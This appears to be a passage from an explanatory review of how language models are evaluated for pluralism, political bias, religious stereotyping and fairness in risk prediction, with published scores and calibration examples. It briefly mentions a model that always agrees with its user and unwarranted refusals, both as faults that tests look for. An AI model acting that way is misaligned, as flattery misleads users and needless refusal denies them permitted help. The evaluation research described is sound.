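Overton pluralism shows everyone the range of reasonable answers instead of one drawn at random. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this, whereas Modular Pluralism needs a separate model to merge the different views into one answer.

Testing this ability requires different measures, and Wu and Bodhwani propose two. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold. If people hold four views on an issue, and a model presents three of them plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, but its validity would fall.

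Neither measure accounts for how many people hold each view, so a model could score perfectly while presenting a fringe position as equal to a popular or well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues call this risk false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. Researchers have also tested this approach less than the others. Of the 29 papers that Wu and Bodhwani could classify by both goal and human reference, only four tested whether models cover the range of human views. None of the four tested this separately for countries or for groups within a population.

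A model can also adapt to the user, for example by arguing from values that the user has stated. To test this, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model's distance from a group's real answers before and after the prompt names the group. If the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the prompt moved the model 0.10 closer to the group. Checking only whether the answers change would not be enough, since they may have moved toward a stereotype of the group. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* also warns that a model that always agrees with its user could deepen polarisation. Adapting is most defensible for questions of personal priority, such as how to weigh salary against free time, and least defensible for questions of fact.

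### How AI companies test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias, and neither matches answers to a population. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each written from five political perspectives, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults:

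- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without a good reason

By this standard, a model that stated political opinions in exactly the same proportions as the public would be biased, because it would present them as its own. OpenAI also objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of everyday use. On its scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models.

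Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health care policy. A grader checks whether both answers are equally thorough and helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. The grader was itself a Claude model, though GPT-5 agreed with 92% of its individual verdicts. The company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) again aims for comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers.

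This test measures equal treatment, and its implicit reference is closer to an even split than to public opinion. Even if 90% of people hold one position and 10% the other, both essays should be equally good. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics that matter most to the public, in which case survey data would help choose the questions but not determine the answers.

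People can also judge a model's answers instead of supplying opinions for it to match. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. Perceived slant still depends on who is judging, because the same answer may look left-wing to a conservative and right-wing to a socialist. Researchers therefore have to choose whose judgments to use, just as they have to choose which population a model should match.

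### Religious minorities in Asia

*Mind the Gap* examines both how models represent people's views and how they describe groups. It compares models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, and reports that the models match the public well on broad social issues but less well on religion. On an alignment score similar to OpinionQA's, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%.

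The evidence that the models have particular trouble with religious opinions is weaker than these figures suggest. Jensen-Shannon divergence hardly differed between religious and non-religious questions for GPT-4o-mini, and for Gemini it was 0.018 lower on the religious ones. The non-religious scores are the same as those for questions on government and politics, the topic on which both models did best. GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic questions, at 88.8%, than on religion. Gemini scored 89.5% on the remaining non-religious questions, slightly below its score for religion.

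Asking three open models questions in the local language brought their answers closer to people's, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. For Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala lowered the divergence from 0.47 to 0.32. Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47, so the size of the benefit depends on the measure.

A separate test, which uses no survey answers, measured how models describe religious groups in India. GPT-4o-mini chose the more plausible of two scenarios about religious identities, some flattering and some negative. The researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by wins and losses. They then subtracted each group's rating for positive scenarios from its rating for negative ones, so a number above zero means the model rated negative descriptions of that group as more plausible.

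| Group | Negative minus positive rating |
| --- | --- |
| Shia Muslims | +28.9 |
| Sunni Muslims | +23.3 |
| Jains | +16.8 |
| Parsis | +16.5 |
| Christians | −5.0 |
| Sikhs | −9.3 |
| Sufis | −10.1 |
| Hindus | −13.0 |

The model therefore favoured negative descriptions of several minorities, but not all. The differences also look small, since a 29-point lead on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons. In another test, which used pairs of sentences about religion, GPT-4o-mini chose the less stereotyped sentence about 92% of the time. But the prompt was to choose the more socially acceptable sentence, and a model can rate a stereotype as unacceptable and still rate it as plausible.

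A close match to national opinion would not rule out such stereotypes. About four in five Indians are Hindu, so a national survey mostly records Hindu opinion. A model could match it without describing Parsis or Shia Muslims accurately. If much of the public held a prejudice against a minority, matching the public's answers about that minority more closely would make the model's descriptions of it worse.

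### Predictions about people

Calibration is more directly linked to fairness when an organisation uses a model to predict something about a person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Researchers can later check whether the prediction was right, and a wrong one can put someone in jail. The results below concern such predictions and don't carry over to comparisons with opinion surveys, because survey answers can't be counted as false alarms.

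A risk score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, people reoffend at the rate their score predicts. For example, 80% of the people with a score of 80% reoffend in each group. If the rates differed between groups, a judge who treated people with equal scores the same would be ignoring a difference in their risk. The table shows a hypothetical score that is calibrated within two groups of 1,000 defendants, where a court detains everyone who scores 80%.

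| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 80% | 500 people, 400 reoffend | 100 people, 80 reoffend |
| Score of 20% | 500 people, 100 reoffend | 900 people, 180 reoffend |
| Overall rate of reoffending | 50% | 26% |
| Share of non-reoffenders detained | 20% | 3% |
| Share of reoffenders released | 20% | 69% |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a person who would not reoffend is about seven times as likely to be detained in group A as in the other group. This happens because the groups have different base rates, or overall rates of reoffending. Group A has more people with high scores, and one in five people with a high score doesn't reoffend.

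Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is almost unavoidable. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts perfectly.

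Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let b be a group's base rate, v the share of detained people who would reoffend, m the share of reoffenders whom the court releases, and f the share of non-reoffenders whom it detains. Then

f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same v but different b, they can't also have the same f and the same m unless the decisions are perfect. In the example, v is 80% in both groups, so the court has to accept unequal error rates or make a detention decision mean something different in each group. The court can't settle this choice mathematically, because it depends on how bad it is to detain someone wrongly, how bad it is to release someone who reoffends, and whether the base rates reflect real behaviour or only who the police arrest.

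Calibration for a few broad groups can also hide errors in smaller ones. Suppose everyone gets a score of 50%, but the true rates are 60% for young men and old women and 40% for old men and young women. If the four groups are the same size, the score is calibrated for men, women, the young and the old, but it is off by 10 percentage points in each of the four groups.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced multicalibration to prevent this. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every sufficiently large group from a long list of overlapping groups, including combinations such as young women. Their algorithm finds a group and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score, corrects the score there, and repeats. Each correction lowers the overall squared error, so the process stops after a limited number of steps. The algorithm needs enough people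 in each group to tell a real error from chance. A multicalibrated score can still produce very different error rates across groups when base rates differ, because the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified applies to any calibrated score that is less than perfect.
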